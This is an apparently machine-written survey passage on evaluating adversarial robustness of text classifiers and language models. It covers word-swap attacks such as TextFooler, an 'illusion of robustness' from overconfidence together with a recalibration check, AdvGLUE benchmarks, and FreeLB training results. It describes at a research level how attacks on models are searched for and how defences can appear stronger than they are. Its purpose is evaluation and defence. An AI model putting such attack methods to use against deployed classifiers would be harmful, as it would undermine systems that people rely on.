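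The closest work to a successor is *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), who test models that give a text a score instead of a class. The models are a retriever built on BERT, a reranker (which sorts search results) built on Qwen3-0.6B, and a reward model (which rates chatbot answers during training) built on Llama-3.2-3B. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first or a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. The altered text therefore doesn't have to keep its meaning, and the results don't carry over directly to synonym attacks.

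The design does fix two weaknesses of the earlier benchmarks. Tamber and colleagues use the same rule to choose a low, medium and high strength for every defence, and they count a failed attack as 512 edits, the maximum allowed, so failures raise the average instead of dropping out of it. With this budget, word swaps proposed by a language model succeeded against the undefended reward model 99.3% of the time, after 49 edits on average. PGD training lowered the success rate to 98.0% and raised the average to 66 edits, while a combination of four training methods resulted in 97.0% and 83 edits. They found that smaller budgets can make models look more robust than they are.

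Defences against one kind of attack often did not protect against another. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score 21.1% of the time with the undefended reranker and 20.1% of the time with the PGD-trained one. Training on such insertions cut this rate to 0.2%, but word swaps still succeeded against that reranker in 95.9% of attempts, compared with 93.8% for the undefended one.

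## Tests that separate real robustness from a blocked attack

Accuracy under attack counts a text as safe whenever the search fails to find a set of swaps that fools the model. The search may fail because no such swaps exist within the rules, or because the model's scores don't guide the search towards them. In the second case, texts that fool the model still exist, and the accuracy figure overstates its robustness. Raina and colleagues call this an illusion of robustness. They showed that extreme confidence alone can triple a model's accuracy under attack, and they proposed a check that exposes the illusion. The check matters most for high-temperature training, which led the 2025 comparison by more than 20 points on three datasets.

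### How the signal disappears

TextFooler and similar attacks compare the model's probability for the correct class before and after each change. With two classes, only the gap *g* between the two raw scores matters, and the softmax formula with temperature *T* reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), where g is the correct class's score minus the other's

The invented example below shows the probability of the correct class for four versions of a review, first at the usual temperature of 1 and then at 0.05. The lower temperature multiplies every gap between class scores by 20.

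| Version of the review | Gap *g* | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.982 | 1.00000000 |
| Without word A | 3 | 0.953 | 1.00000000 |
| Without word B | 1 | 0.731 | 1.00000000 |
| With two words swapped | −1 | 0.269 | 0.00000000 |

At *T* = 1, the probabilities show that word B matters far more than word A. At *T* = 0.05, the first three probabilities differ from 1 by at most about two parts in a billion. Single-precision arithmetic, a common number format for neural networks, has no value between about 0.99999994 and 1, so it rounds all three to exactly 1. The attack then has no basis for ranking the words or keeping a first swap that brings the model closer to a mistake. But the text in the last row fools the model at both temperatures, because dividing two scores by the same positive number never changes which is larger.

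A very high temperature can also hide the signal, by pushing every probability towards 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes.

Raina and colleagues measured how much extreme confidence disturbs the ranking step. They ranked the words of each film review twice, first using a model's ordinary probabilities and then using sharpened ones. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With two classes and exact arithmetic, sharpening would not change TextFooler's order, because a smaller gap between the two class scores always gives a smaller probability, so rounding is the likely cause.

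This result qualifies the more reassuring view in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). That paper tested a defence that trains a second model on the first model's probabilities at a raised temperature, and robustness rose only slightly. The paper suggests that hiding the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) has little effect on an attack that uses the gradient only to rank words. The attacks in the 2024 experiments instead rank words by changes in probability, and extreme confidence can distort that ranking.

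### Higher scores without a single changed answer

The main experiment used DeBERTa and Rotten Tomatoes, the film-review dataset that other papers call MR. Raina and colleagues trained the model normally, then lowered its temperature at test time. This changed none of its predictions, so clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. When they recalibrated the model before the attack so that its confidence was no longer extreme, accuracy under attack fell back to 17.82%.

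The effect of sharpening varied with the attack and the dataset. It raised accuracy from 20.42% to 59.29% under PWWS, but only from 31.39% to 37.71% under BAE. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.63% to 84.79%, higher than with any defence in the TextDefender comparison, although the sharpened model classifies any given text exactly as the undefended one does.

A training method can accidentally make a model as confident as lowering the temperature would. The researchers first noticed this in DDi-AT, their text version of an adversarial training method from computer vision. It seemed to make DeBERTa three times as robust, but it also made the model almost 100% confident in nearly all its predictions. They traced the confidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same length. Gradient clipping, the more usual technique, shortens only updates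 that exceed a limit, and it left confidence at its normal level. A plausible explanation is that updates would normally become small once the model classifies the training texts correctly, but normalisation keeps them at full length, which continues to push the raw scores apart.

The table shows percentages for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, averaged over training runs.

| Training | Average confidence, unaltered texts | Accuracy under TextFooler | Same, after recalibration |
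|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08 | 17.82 | 17.80 |
| Ordinary, sharpened at test time | 99.98 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PGD | 97.56 | 19.92 | 19.90 |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 58.02 | 17.73 |
| DDi-AT | 99.97 | 56.54 | 18.36 |

PGD with gradient normalisation has the highest score before recalibration and the lowest after it. Plain PGD and plain FreeLB hardly change, with FreeLB scoring 19.51% before and 19.50% after. Their gains over ordinary training are small, but this kind of illusion doesn't explain them.

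The results for ASCC are less reliable. Under each of the four attacks, the version with gradient normalisation after recalibration has the same accuracy, to two decimal places, as the plain version without recalibration. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match this closely, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

A developer who tunes a defence by unchecked accuracy can also end up choosing the least robust setting. Raina and colleagues tried five settings of DDi-AT and measured accuracy under PWWS. The setting with the highest unchecked accuracy, 61.07%, had the lowest accuracy after recalibration, 23.08%. Another setting had the lowest unchecked accuracy, 31.68%, but fell only to 29.92%.

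### What an evaluator should check

In the recommended check, the evaluator first fits a temperature on ordinary labelled texts, so that the model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. The evaluator then runs the attack on the rescaled model. Finally, the evaluator runs the original model on the texts that the attack produced and reports its accuracy.

The last step works because rescaling leaves every prediction unchanged, so a text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) illustrates this with classifiers that detect malicious instructions hidden in text. Rescaling with a fitted temperature roughly halved their calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. But a DeBERTa detector wrongly flagged the same 38.25% of a set of difficult harmless texts before and after rescaling.

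Fitting the temperature can fail. Raina and colleagues tested a model with extremely low confidence, and its accuracy under PWWS was 25.17% before the simple check and 27.58% after it. The model's average confidence was still 50.00004%, so the check had not recalibrated it. A slower version, which searches for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage, lowered accuracy to 20.86%, close to the ordinary model's 20.42%. Raina and colleagues recommend the simple version as a minimum for every robustness evaluation. An evaluator who uses it should confirm that confidence has returned to a normal range, and should count a text as safe only if the model withstands the attack both with and without rescaling.

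Reusing texts that fooled another model is a much weaker test than recalibration. When the researchers gave DDi-AT the texts that TextFooler had found against the ordinary model, its accuracy was 52.47%, only four points below the unchecked score. Recalibration reduced accuracy to 18.36%.

A defence that passes the temperature check can still get part of its score because the attack's search was blocked. For example, rescaling does not remove randomness from a model's answers or make a greedy search more thorough. Such randomness contributed to PURE's results.

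### High-temperature training, with and without the check

A model trained at a high temperature can block an attack just as a sharpened model can, if it does not divide its logits by that temperature at test time. Raina and colleagues proposed high-temperature training as a source of real robustness, so they applied their own check to it. At a training temperature of 200, DeBERTa scored 56.62% under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes without the check and 26.83% with it. The comparable model trained at a temperature of 1 scored 18.79% with the check. The check therefore reduced the apparent gain from almost 38 points to about eight, and the checked score varied considerably between training runs (a standard deviation of 4.57 points).

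The paper suggests that the wider gaps this training creates between raw scores make the predicted class harder to change. Wider gaps can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the scores by ten widens every gap but also multiplies the effect of every word swap by ten, so no prediction changes. Any real gain must come from a change in how the model responds to words, relative to the size of its scores. The paper leaves a rigorous explanation to future work.

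Wang and Lin trained at a temperature of 10 and reported much larger gains. Both papers give results for that temperature on the same film-review data, under TextAttack's default version of TextFooler:

| Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | Raina and colleagues: *T* = 1 | *T* = 10, checked | Gain | Wang and Lin: no defence | *T* = 10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.01 | 25.88 | 4.87 | 3.94 | 35.27 | 31.33 |
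| RoBERTa | 17.01 | 21.96 | 4.95 | 6.75 | 42.40 | 35.65 |
| DeBERTa | 18.79 | 23.23 | 4.44 | 9.94 | 47.84 | 37.90 |

Wang and Lin credit TTSO with counteracting the illusion of robustness, but their paper describes no recalibration before the attack, so most of their reported gain is probably an illusion. Sharpening alone can produce gains of this size. In the 2024 experiments, it raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 21.01% to 45.84% without changing any answers.

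The number of queries is weak evidence that TTSO blocks the attack's search. On SST-2, TextBugger needed about 96 queries per text against BERT with TTSO, which kept 50.85% accuracy. It used only 48 against DeBERTa with label smoothing, which kept slightly more accuracy, 54.48%. An attack that can't rank the words must try more of them, so a blocked search would explain the difference, but real robustness can also raise the number of queries.

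The conclusion remains an inference because Wang and Lin report no recalibrated scores. The two papers' baselines also differ widely, with undefended BERT keeping 21.01% accuracy in one and 3.94% in the other on the same dataset and under the same named attack settings. The models or the attack software must have differed, and that difference could have changed the effect of high-temperature training. Wang and Lin apply the temperature during training, but do not state whether the division by 10 remained in place during the attack. If it did, the attacked models may have had ordinary confidence, and the gains would be harder to dismiss. Their code should show whether it did, and rerunning the attack on recalibrated models would show how much of the gain is real.

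If TTSO's real gain for Wang and Lin's BERT were also about five points, the model's accuracy on film reviews would be roughly 9%. That could reverse the 2025 ranking, because standard label smoothing scored 13.60% and PGD 12.85%, though Wang and Lin describe no check for those defences either.

Even the smaller gains that remained after checking do not appear on every dataset. With DeBERTa at a temperature of 10, accuracy under TextFooler rose by five points on MRPC and nearly four on a grammar dataset, but fell by almost two on a question-answering dataset. On AG News, accuracy fell from 29.46% at a temperature of 1 to 23.50% at 20. When Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of the AG News texts, the same increase in temperature raised accuracy from 32.33% to 38.33%, and they could not explain the reversal.

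*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that high-temperature training makes image classifiers far more robust to gradient-based attacks. Extreme confidence can block such attacks without making a classifier more robust, so those gains also need a test that separates the two effects.

### Voting and averaging

Defences that classify many random versions of a text, such as SAFER and RanMASK, can hide the signal without unusual confidence in any single answer. They can average the raw scores over all the versions, or let each version cast one vote for a class and report the shares of the vote as probabilities. Li and colleagues used averaging in their main TextDefender results, and compared it with voting on AG News:

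| Accuracy (%) | No attack, both methods | TextFooler, averaged scores | TextFooler, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

Suppose a classifier uses 100 versions of a news item, and the correct class leads by 4 in each. A word swap cuts the lead to 2 in every version. The average lead also falls to 2, which shows that the swap helped the attack, but the vote stays at 100 to 0. If the score is based on the vote, an attack that keeps a swap only when the score falls will discard this one, even if two or three such swaps together would have changed the answer.

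The difference between the two RanMASK rows supports this explanation. When the defence hides only 5% of the words, the versions are nearly identical and tend to vote together, and voting adds 47 points. When it hides 90%, the versions share much less text and presumably disagree more often. The vote shares then change gradually, so the attack can use them to guide its search, and voting adds only ten points.

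Voting is harder to judge than temperature because it can change the final answer. If a few versions favour one class very strongly and most favour another slightly, averaging and voting disagree, so a text that fools the averaging classifier may not fool the voting one. Some of the 47 points could therefore reflect real robustness. A direct test would give the voting classifier the texts that fooled the averaging one and count how many also fool it, but the TextDefender results include no such test. Li and colleagues expect voting to help considerably in practice, but recommend averaged scores for demonstrating that a defence works.

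Blocking an attack still has some value for a classifier's operator, because outside attackers who rely on the model's scores will find fewer texts that fool it. The operator could get much of the same protection from an undefended model by returning only the predicted class. But the model would remain just as vulnerable to attacks that need only the class, and to anyone who finds a fooling text by other means.

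## Adversarial GLUE: one fixed, human-checked test set for every model

Extreme confidence can block an attack only while the attack is searching for altered texts that fool the model. Sharpening a model's probabilities does not help if researchers prepare the altered texts in advance and give every model the same ones. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built such a set, usually called AdvGLUE, from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Using a fixed set also made it practical to have people check the machine-made texts before anyone tested a model on them.

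### Five tasks and 14 methods

AdvGLUE covers five GLUE tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a film review as positive or negative. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. RTE is similar but has only two answers, implied or not. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

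Ten of the 14 methods alter existing texts automatically, five by changing words and five by changing sentences. The other four supply examples that people wrote by hand or from templates. CheckList and StressTest each count twice because they provide both distracting additions and templates. The table gives one example per type and the number of texts in the test set.

| Type | Texts | Example | Correct answer → models' answer |
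|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from word vectors (TextFooler) | 431 | "chest" becomes "torso" in a question about body fat | Different questions → same |
| Misspellings (TextBugger) | 933 | "huge" becomes "hu ge" | No answer → answer |
| BERT's predictions (BERT-Attack) | 324 | "far less funny" becomes "far smaller funny" | Negative → positive |
| HowNet substitutes (PSO) | 496 | "influenced your life" becomes "infected your life" | Same question → different |
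| Mixture of the above (CompAttack) | 362 | "bubble" becomes "bybble" | Positive → negative |
| Changed syntax (SCPN, T3, AdvFever) | 672 | "has never really let this idea go" becomes "had never…" | Contradicted → implied |
| Distraction (StressTest, CheckList) | 1,013 | "and true is true" added to a sentence | Implied → contradicted |
| CheckList templates | 303 | "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" | Positive → negative |
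| StressTest number problems | 194 | Cleaning a house in 3 hours implies less than 6 hours | Implied → contradicted |
| ANLI, written to fool models | 193 | A model on the cover of Vogue Italia "lives in Italy" | Left open → contradicted |
| AdvSQuAD, false answers | 57 | A question about the Super Bowl, with the date of the "Champ Bowl" | No answer → answer |

The test set has 4,978 texts: 1,864 for MNLI, 1,420 for SST-2, 968 for QNLI, 422 for QQP and 304 for RTE. The team also published a separate development set of 738 texts for practice. About a quarter of the test texts come from the three methods that only replace words with other words, so the overall score mostly measures other kinds of difficulty.

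### From successful attack to test item

The team attacked three models trained on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models that decide together. The source texts came from GLUE's public development sets. A successful word-level attack then had to pass four filters:

1. It had to fool the other two models as well.
2. It could change at most 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five crowdworkers had to agree on its label.
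4. That label had to match the original one.

For sentence-level attacks, the second filter kept the versions most similar to the original according to an automatic score. To qualify, crowdworkers had to get 85% of a batch of 20 ordinary GLUE examples right, and between 33 and 70 of the 100 candidates for each task did.

This is how many successful word-level attacks each filter removed, in percent:

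| | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool the other models | 61.5 | 41.4 | 56.0 | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| Changed too many words | 16.0 | 39.4 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.0 |
| Workers disagreed | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Workers chose another label | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Kept | 10.4 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of the machine-made examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but their own breakdown doesn't support that. The workers rejected only 10% to 14% of all the texts. The two automatic filters had already removed 77% to 85%, including texts that failed to fool a second model, which may still be valid.

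That is still 54% to 71% of the texts they read, a poor result for the attacks. The transfer filter probably made it worse. If an alteration reverses a text's meaning, any competent model will change its answer, so such texts pass the filter easily.

The final set is cleaner than the raw attacks but still has flaws. One of the paper's examples starts from the questions "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" The attack changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both questions are now about the same age. The official label is still "not equivalent", so the models' answer is scored as wrong even though it looks right. Workers also did not check about 35% of the test texts, because the team considered the distractions and hand-written examples already valid.

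Wang and colleagues also estimated human accuracy on the checked texts at 85% to 92%, depending on the task. They compared one of the five workers, chosen at random, with the majority of all five. Since at least four of the five had to agree, the expected figure could not be much lower than 80%, whatever the quality of the texts.

### Clean score, adversarial score and gap

The team trained large versions of several models on GLUE's ordinary training data and tested them on both sets. SMART is a defence that penalises a model when small shifts in its word vectors change its output. All figures are averages over the five tasks, in percent or percentage points. The last column covers only the texts made with TextFooler.

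| Model | GLUE (clean) | AdvGLUE | Gap | TextFooler texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 | 65.1 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 | 66.7 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 | 60.0 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 | 38.9 | 62.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 | 56.5 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 | 43.1 |
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 | 42.0 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.7 | 30.3 | 55.4 | 45.2 |

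The public AdvGLUE leaderboard has the same order, with two later entries above DeBERTa's 0.609. CreAT reached 0.625 in March 2022, and an unnamed model from the institute CASIA reached 0.655 that July. The leaderboard also lists RoBERTa versions trained with FreeLB (0.505) and InfoBERT (0.460).

SMART raised RoBERTa's score on the full test set by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4, so whether it helped as a defence depended on the model. On the TextFooler texts alone, it improved both models' scores.

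ELECTRA had the highest clean score and one of the lowest adversarial scores. Nearly all of its adversarial shortfall against DeBERTa comes from two tasks, MNLI and RTE. It scored 14.6% and 20.2% on the two parts of MNLI and 23.0% on RTE, far worse than guessing, but its accuracy on the other three tasks was within a point of DeBERTa's. Either ELECTRA made the same mistakes as the attacked models unusually often on these two tasks, or there was a scoring error, such as a mix-up of labels.

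The gap also overstates the effect of the alterations. The clean score covers GLUE's whole development set, while the machine-made texts come from originals on which attacks succeeded, which were probably harder to begin with. The hand-written examples have no unaltered version. DeBERTa scored 74.9% on the misspelt texts and 22.8% on the hand-written examples from ANLI, which are difficult but not altered.

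### Transfer from the models attacked

A fixed set needs only one query per text and works with a chatbot that returns just an answer. Its drawback is that it measures transfer, meaning how often texts that fooled BERT and RoBERTa also fool another model.

From the filtered attacks, the team kept only texts that all three attacked models got wrong. A BERT retrained from a different random start is similar to those models and probably shares many of their errors, so its score of 33.7% partly reflects how the team chose the texts. Robustness therefore can't account for all of DeBERTa's 27-point lead over BERT. The fairest comparison for a defence is with an undefended model of the same type.

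Wang and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a model could rank higher on the leaderboard by making different errors from the attacked models, not fewer errors. They respond that their filters select for weaknesses shared across architectures and cite ELECTRA's low score as evidence, but this evidence is weak because the score is so uneven.

A fixed set is also not adapted to the tested model's own weaknesses. A model could classify all 4,978 texts correctly and still fail when attacked with TextFooler. Raina and colleagues had found the same problem when they reused texts that fooled another model.

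### New texts from newer models

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE while the test labels were still secret. Neither model had been fine-tuned on GLUE for the test. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with each model's best prompt. The encoder is evidently the CASIA entry, with its scores averaged slightly differently.

| | Clean | AdvGLUE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
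| Best leaderboard encoder | 92.7 | 65.8 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4 | 88.3 | 78.4 | 9.9 |

GPT-4 is clearly ahead on the altered texts. GPT-3.5 is roughly level with the encoder, and the gap between its clean and altered scores is much smaller mostly because its clean score is lower. Warning the models in the prompt about typos and synonyms made no consistent difference. Word-level attacks fooled GPT-4 on 20% of texts and sentence-level attacks on 32%, so word swaps found against BERT transferred less well.

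The same researchers then made AdvGLUE++ by attacking the open chatbots Alpaca (7 billion parameters), Vicuna and StableVicuna (13 billion each). They used five word-level attacks and guided the search by the probability the chatbot assigned to each possible answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% on AdvGLUE to between 56% and 63% on AdvGLUE++, depending on which chatbot the attacks had targeted. GPT-3.5's fell from 67% to between 49% and 60%.

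This shows how much a fixed set depends on the models used to build it, but some of the fall may come from wrong labels. *DecodingTrust* describes no human check of AdvGLUE++, and workers had rejected more than half of the word-level texts they were shown for AdvGLUE. GPT-4 got 92% of QQP right on AdvGLUE but only 23% on the AdvGLUE++ version made with Alpaca, where guessing would give about 50%.

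*PromptRobust* (2023), first released as PromptBench, alters the instruction instead of the text to be classified. For example, its attacks misspell or reword the request to say whether a review is positive or negative. The benchmark covers 4,788 prompts and 13 datasets. For SST-2 alone, each model classifies 872 reviews under seven attacks on 12 prompts, a total of 73,248 predictions. The main measure is the performance drop rate that Wang and Lin later used. It can be negative, because an altered instruction sometimes works better than the original.

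PromptRobust helps show whether a system depends on the exact wording of its instructions. It is of little use for judging how the system handles an attacker who controls only the review, as is usual in word substitution attacks.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested 121 language models on a broad set of safety and security benchmarks, and published task-by-task AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ results for 20 of them. Some labels in their tables are misleading, since "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini and "Claude-4.5" is the small Haiku model. They ran the commercial models in November and December 2025. These are average accuracies over the five tasks, in percent:

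| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 85.4 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 83.3 | 67.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 77.5 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8 | 57.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 70.0 | 60.2 |

AdvGLUE still separates the top of this list from the bottom, but not models with similar scores. The test used 576 texts, which gives each average a sampling margin of about 3.5 points, and 12 of the 20 models lie within six points of one another. Gemini's 85.4% also leaves little room for improvement, since it is already about as high as the agreement between a single crowdworker and the majority. The results don't cover the largest Gemini, GPT-5 or Claude models of the time, whose scores may be even closer together.

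Deniz and colleagues give no scores for the unaltered texts, so it is also unclear how much of the remaining spread in scores reflects robustness. A model may lose points on MNLI simply because it distinguishes "contradicted" from "left open" differently from the annotators.

AdvGLUE++ has 38,054 texts, so sampling error is small, but its labels look unreliable. On RTE, which has two possible answers, all 20 models scored between 42% and 58%, about what they would get by guessing. The same models scored 78% to 96% on AdvGLUE's RTE texts. Wrong labels are a likely reason for the low scores on AdvGLUE++. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a newer benchmark for text and images, adds label checks, which excluded many apparent attack successes. Researchers still use AdvGLUE++, for example to test compressed language models in *Decomposed Trust* (2025).

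In the aiXamine tests, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 56.9% over both sets, but a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged only 2.6%. Random guessing would score about 47%, so the second model probably failed to give answers in the expected form, perhaps because its reasoning ran past the limit of 2,048 tokens. Deniz and colleagues instead call the drop a collapse of robustness and attribute it to overconfident predictions.

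Leakage is a further problem, because any recent model could have been trained on both the texts and the answers. The AdvGLUE team kept the test labels secret until 25 January 2024, then published the whole test set with annotations. The aiXamine tests use 576 texts, the same number as the development set without one part of MNLI, and that set has been public since 2021. Scores of 70% to 85% don't suggest that models memorised the whole set, but memorising some of it could easily account for a few points of difference. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), which tests current models on GLUE's development sets, includes contamination checks and newly written items for this reason.

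Newly altered texts avoid the leak, at least until someone publishes them. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 95% to 79% on 100 questions about everyday physical tasks. With extended reasoning on, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points across tasks, the most of any leading model tested. The errors were random rather than chosen to do the most damage.

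*Brittlebench* (2026) applies many such changes to six multiple-choice tests, including the harder science questions of GPQA, and compares the models' rankings before and after. With typos, the rank correlation was 0.82 when the prompt contained no worked examples and 0.95 when it did. Changing the quotation marks affected the rankings more than typos did, with a correlation of 0.67 without worked examples.

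## What the comparisons show about FreeLB and other embedding-trained models

Training with FreeLB barely changed RoBERTa's score on the fixed texts of Adversarial GLUE. When an attack searches for new texts, published results for FreeLB range from a gain of 19 points to a loss of one. Much of that variation is associated with text length. FreeLB helps clearly on news items and usually on long film reviews, but only slightly on single sentences. FreeLB++, the variant that led the TextDefender comparison, has also helped in most later tests, though its gains under TextFooler were always smaller than in 2021.

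### How the training works

FreeLB, PGD and TAVAT all try to solve the same two-level problem. Write X for the matrix of a text's word vectors, y for its correct class, θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, which measures the model's error. With a shift δ added to the word vectors, the objective is

min over θ of the average over training texts of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(X + δ, y; θ) ]

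The inner part searches for the most harmful shift δ no larger than ε, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the error at that shift. The size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of δ, so all the words of a text share one limit.

Finding the worst shift exactly is impractical, so the methods approach it in short steps. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, handle each batch of training texts as follows:

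1. Draw a small random shift.
2. Run the model on the shifted vectors. One backward pass then gives two gradients, one for the model's parameters and one for the shift.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total, where K is the number of steps.
4. Move the shift a distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
5. If the shift is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε (the projection).
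6. After K rounds of steps 2 to 5, update the model once, using the total.

If g is the gradient for the shift and Π is the projection, steps 4 and 5 amount to

δ_t = Π(δ_(t−1) + α g / ‖g‖)

FreeLB is short for "free large batch". The parameter gradients take almost no extra computation, because the backward pass used to update the shift also produces them, and averaging over K shifts resembles training on a batch K times as large. FreeLB also keeps the same dropout mask (the random set of units switched off during training) for all K rounds, so that every step optimises the shift for the same network.

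PGD, which comes from computer vision, takes the same steps as FreeLB but trains the model only on the last shift. That shift is normally the most harmful, so PGD trains the model more strongly to resist shifts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, estimate the difference with a first-order approximation. It treats the loss on a shifted text as the ordinary loss plus a penalty for each step. With K steps, the penalties have a total weight of K in PGD and (K + 1)/2 in FreeLB, or 5 and 3 for five steps.

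TAVAT (also written TA-VAT) sets the shift for each token separately, taking account of the token's importance. InfoBERT adds an information bottleneck, a loss term that discourages the model from keeping details of the text it doesn't need for its answer. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* introduces a later method, CreAT, which looks for shifts that change the encoder's internal representation of the text. The paper reports that CreAT is less sensitive to the number and size of the steps.

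### A method for raising ordinary accuracy

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues say they studied how adversarial training affects ordinary accuracy rather than its security benefits, and they ran no attacks that change words. In their main results, FreeLB raised BERT's average GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8.

The FreeLB paper measured robustness to shifts in the word vectors, using a 2,000-step search for the shift that raised the loss most within a small distance of each text. On RTE, the median rise in loss was 0.00030 for the model trained with FreeLB, 0.00047 for PGD and 0.00051 for ordinary training. FreeLB also had the smallest median rise on the other two datasets tested.

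The paper calls its embedding-based adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can move vectors in ways that no word swap could, but this is true only if the allowed region also contains the swaps. A swap moves one word's vector all the way to another word's and leaves the other words unchanged, and a shift that has to stay small may not reach the second word's vector. Good results inside a small region are therefore weak evidence of how well a model resists TextFooler.

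### FreeLB against the undefended model

Several groups have since attacked models trained with FreeLB. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) tested FreeLB on SST-2, let the attacks change at most 15% of the words, and averaged the results over three training runs. Zhu, Liu and colleagues built their versions of PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT on the TextDefender code and tested them on four datasets.

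The table gives accuracy under TextFooler in percent, except in the last row, where the texts are fixed. Gains are in percentage points, calculated before rounding. A dash means the authors state no limit on changed words.

| Comparison | Dataset | Model | Limit on changed words | No defence | FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AG News | BERT | 30% | 19.1 | 31.6 | +12.5 |
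| Hoang and colleagues | AG News | BERT | 30% | 36.8 | 49.9 | +13.1 |
| Hoang and colleagues | AG News | RoBERTa | 30% | 41.0 | 52.0 | +11.0 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | AG News | BERT | – | 20.5 | 32.3 | +11.8 |
| Li and colleagues | IMDB | BERT | 10% | 10.3 | 29.4 | +19.1 |
| Hoang and colleagues | IMDB | BERT | 10% | 11.9 | 28.9 | +17.0 |
| Hoang and colleagues | IMDB | RoBERTa | 10% | 11.4 | 29.8 | +18.4 |
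| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | IMDB | BERT | – | 24.5 | 27.5 | +3.0 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | QNLI | BERT | – | 8.8 | 14.4 | +5.6 |
| *Information Bottleneck* | SST-2 | BERT | 15% | 25.3 | 29.5 | +4.2 |
| Wang and colleagues (PURE) | SST-2 | BERT | None | 6.3 | 10.8 | +4.4 |
| Wang and Lin | SST-2 | BERT | None | 6.6 | 8.6 | +2.0 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | SST-2 | BERT | – | 8.1 | 10.0 | +1.8 |
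| Wang and Lin | SST-2 | RoBERTa | None | 7.8 | 6.4 | −1.4 |
| Raina and colleagues | MR | DeBERTa | None | 17.8 | 19.5 | +1.7 |
| Adversarial GLUE leaderboard | Five tasks | RoBERTa | Fixed texts | 50.2 | 50.5 | +0.3 |

The four gains on AG News lie between 11 and 13 points, unusually good agreement for this literature, even though the undefended scores range from 19% to 41%. Three of the four gains on IMDB also agree, at 17 to 19 points. The fourth comes from a test where the undefended score was 24.5%, more than twice as high as in the others, so the attack or the model must have differed considerably.

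On one-sentence film reviews, no gain exceeds 4.4 points, and several are within sampling error, but Wang and Lin's full results suggest a small real effect. Across 16 combinations of four datasets and four models, FreeLB improved accuracy under TextFooler in ten, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one, with an average gain of 1.7 points. Under TextBugger, it improved accuracy in 13 of the 16, with an average gain of 2.8 points. Gains this small hardly matter to someone running a classifier that an attack can still fool on most texts.

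### PGD, TAVAT and InfoBERT

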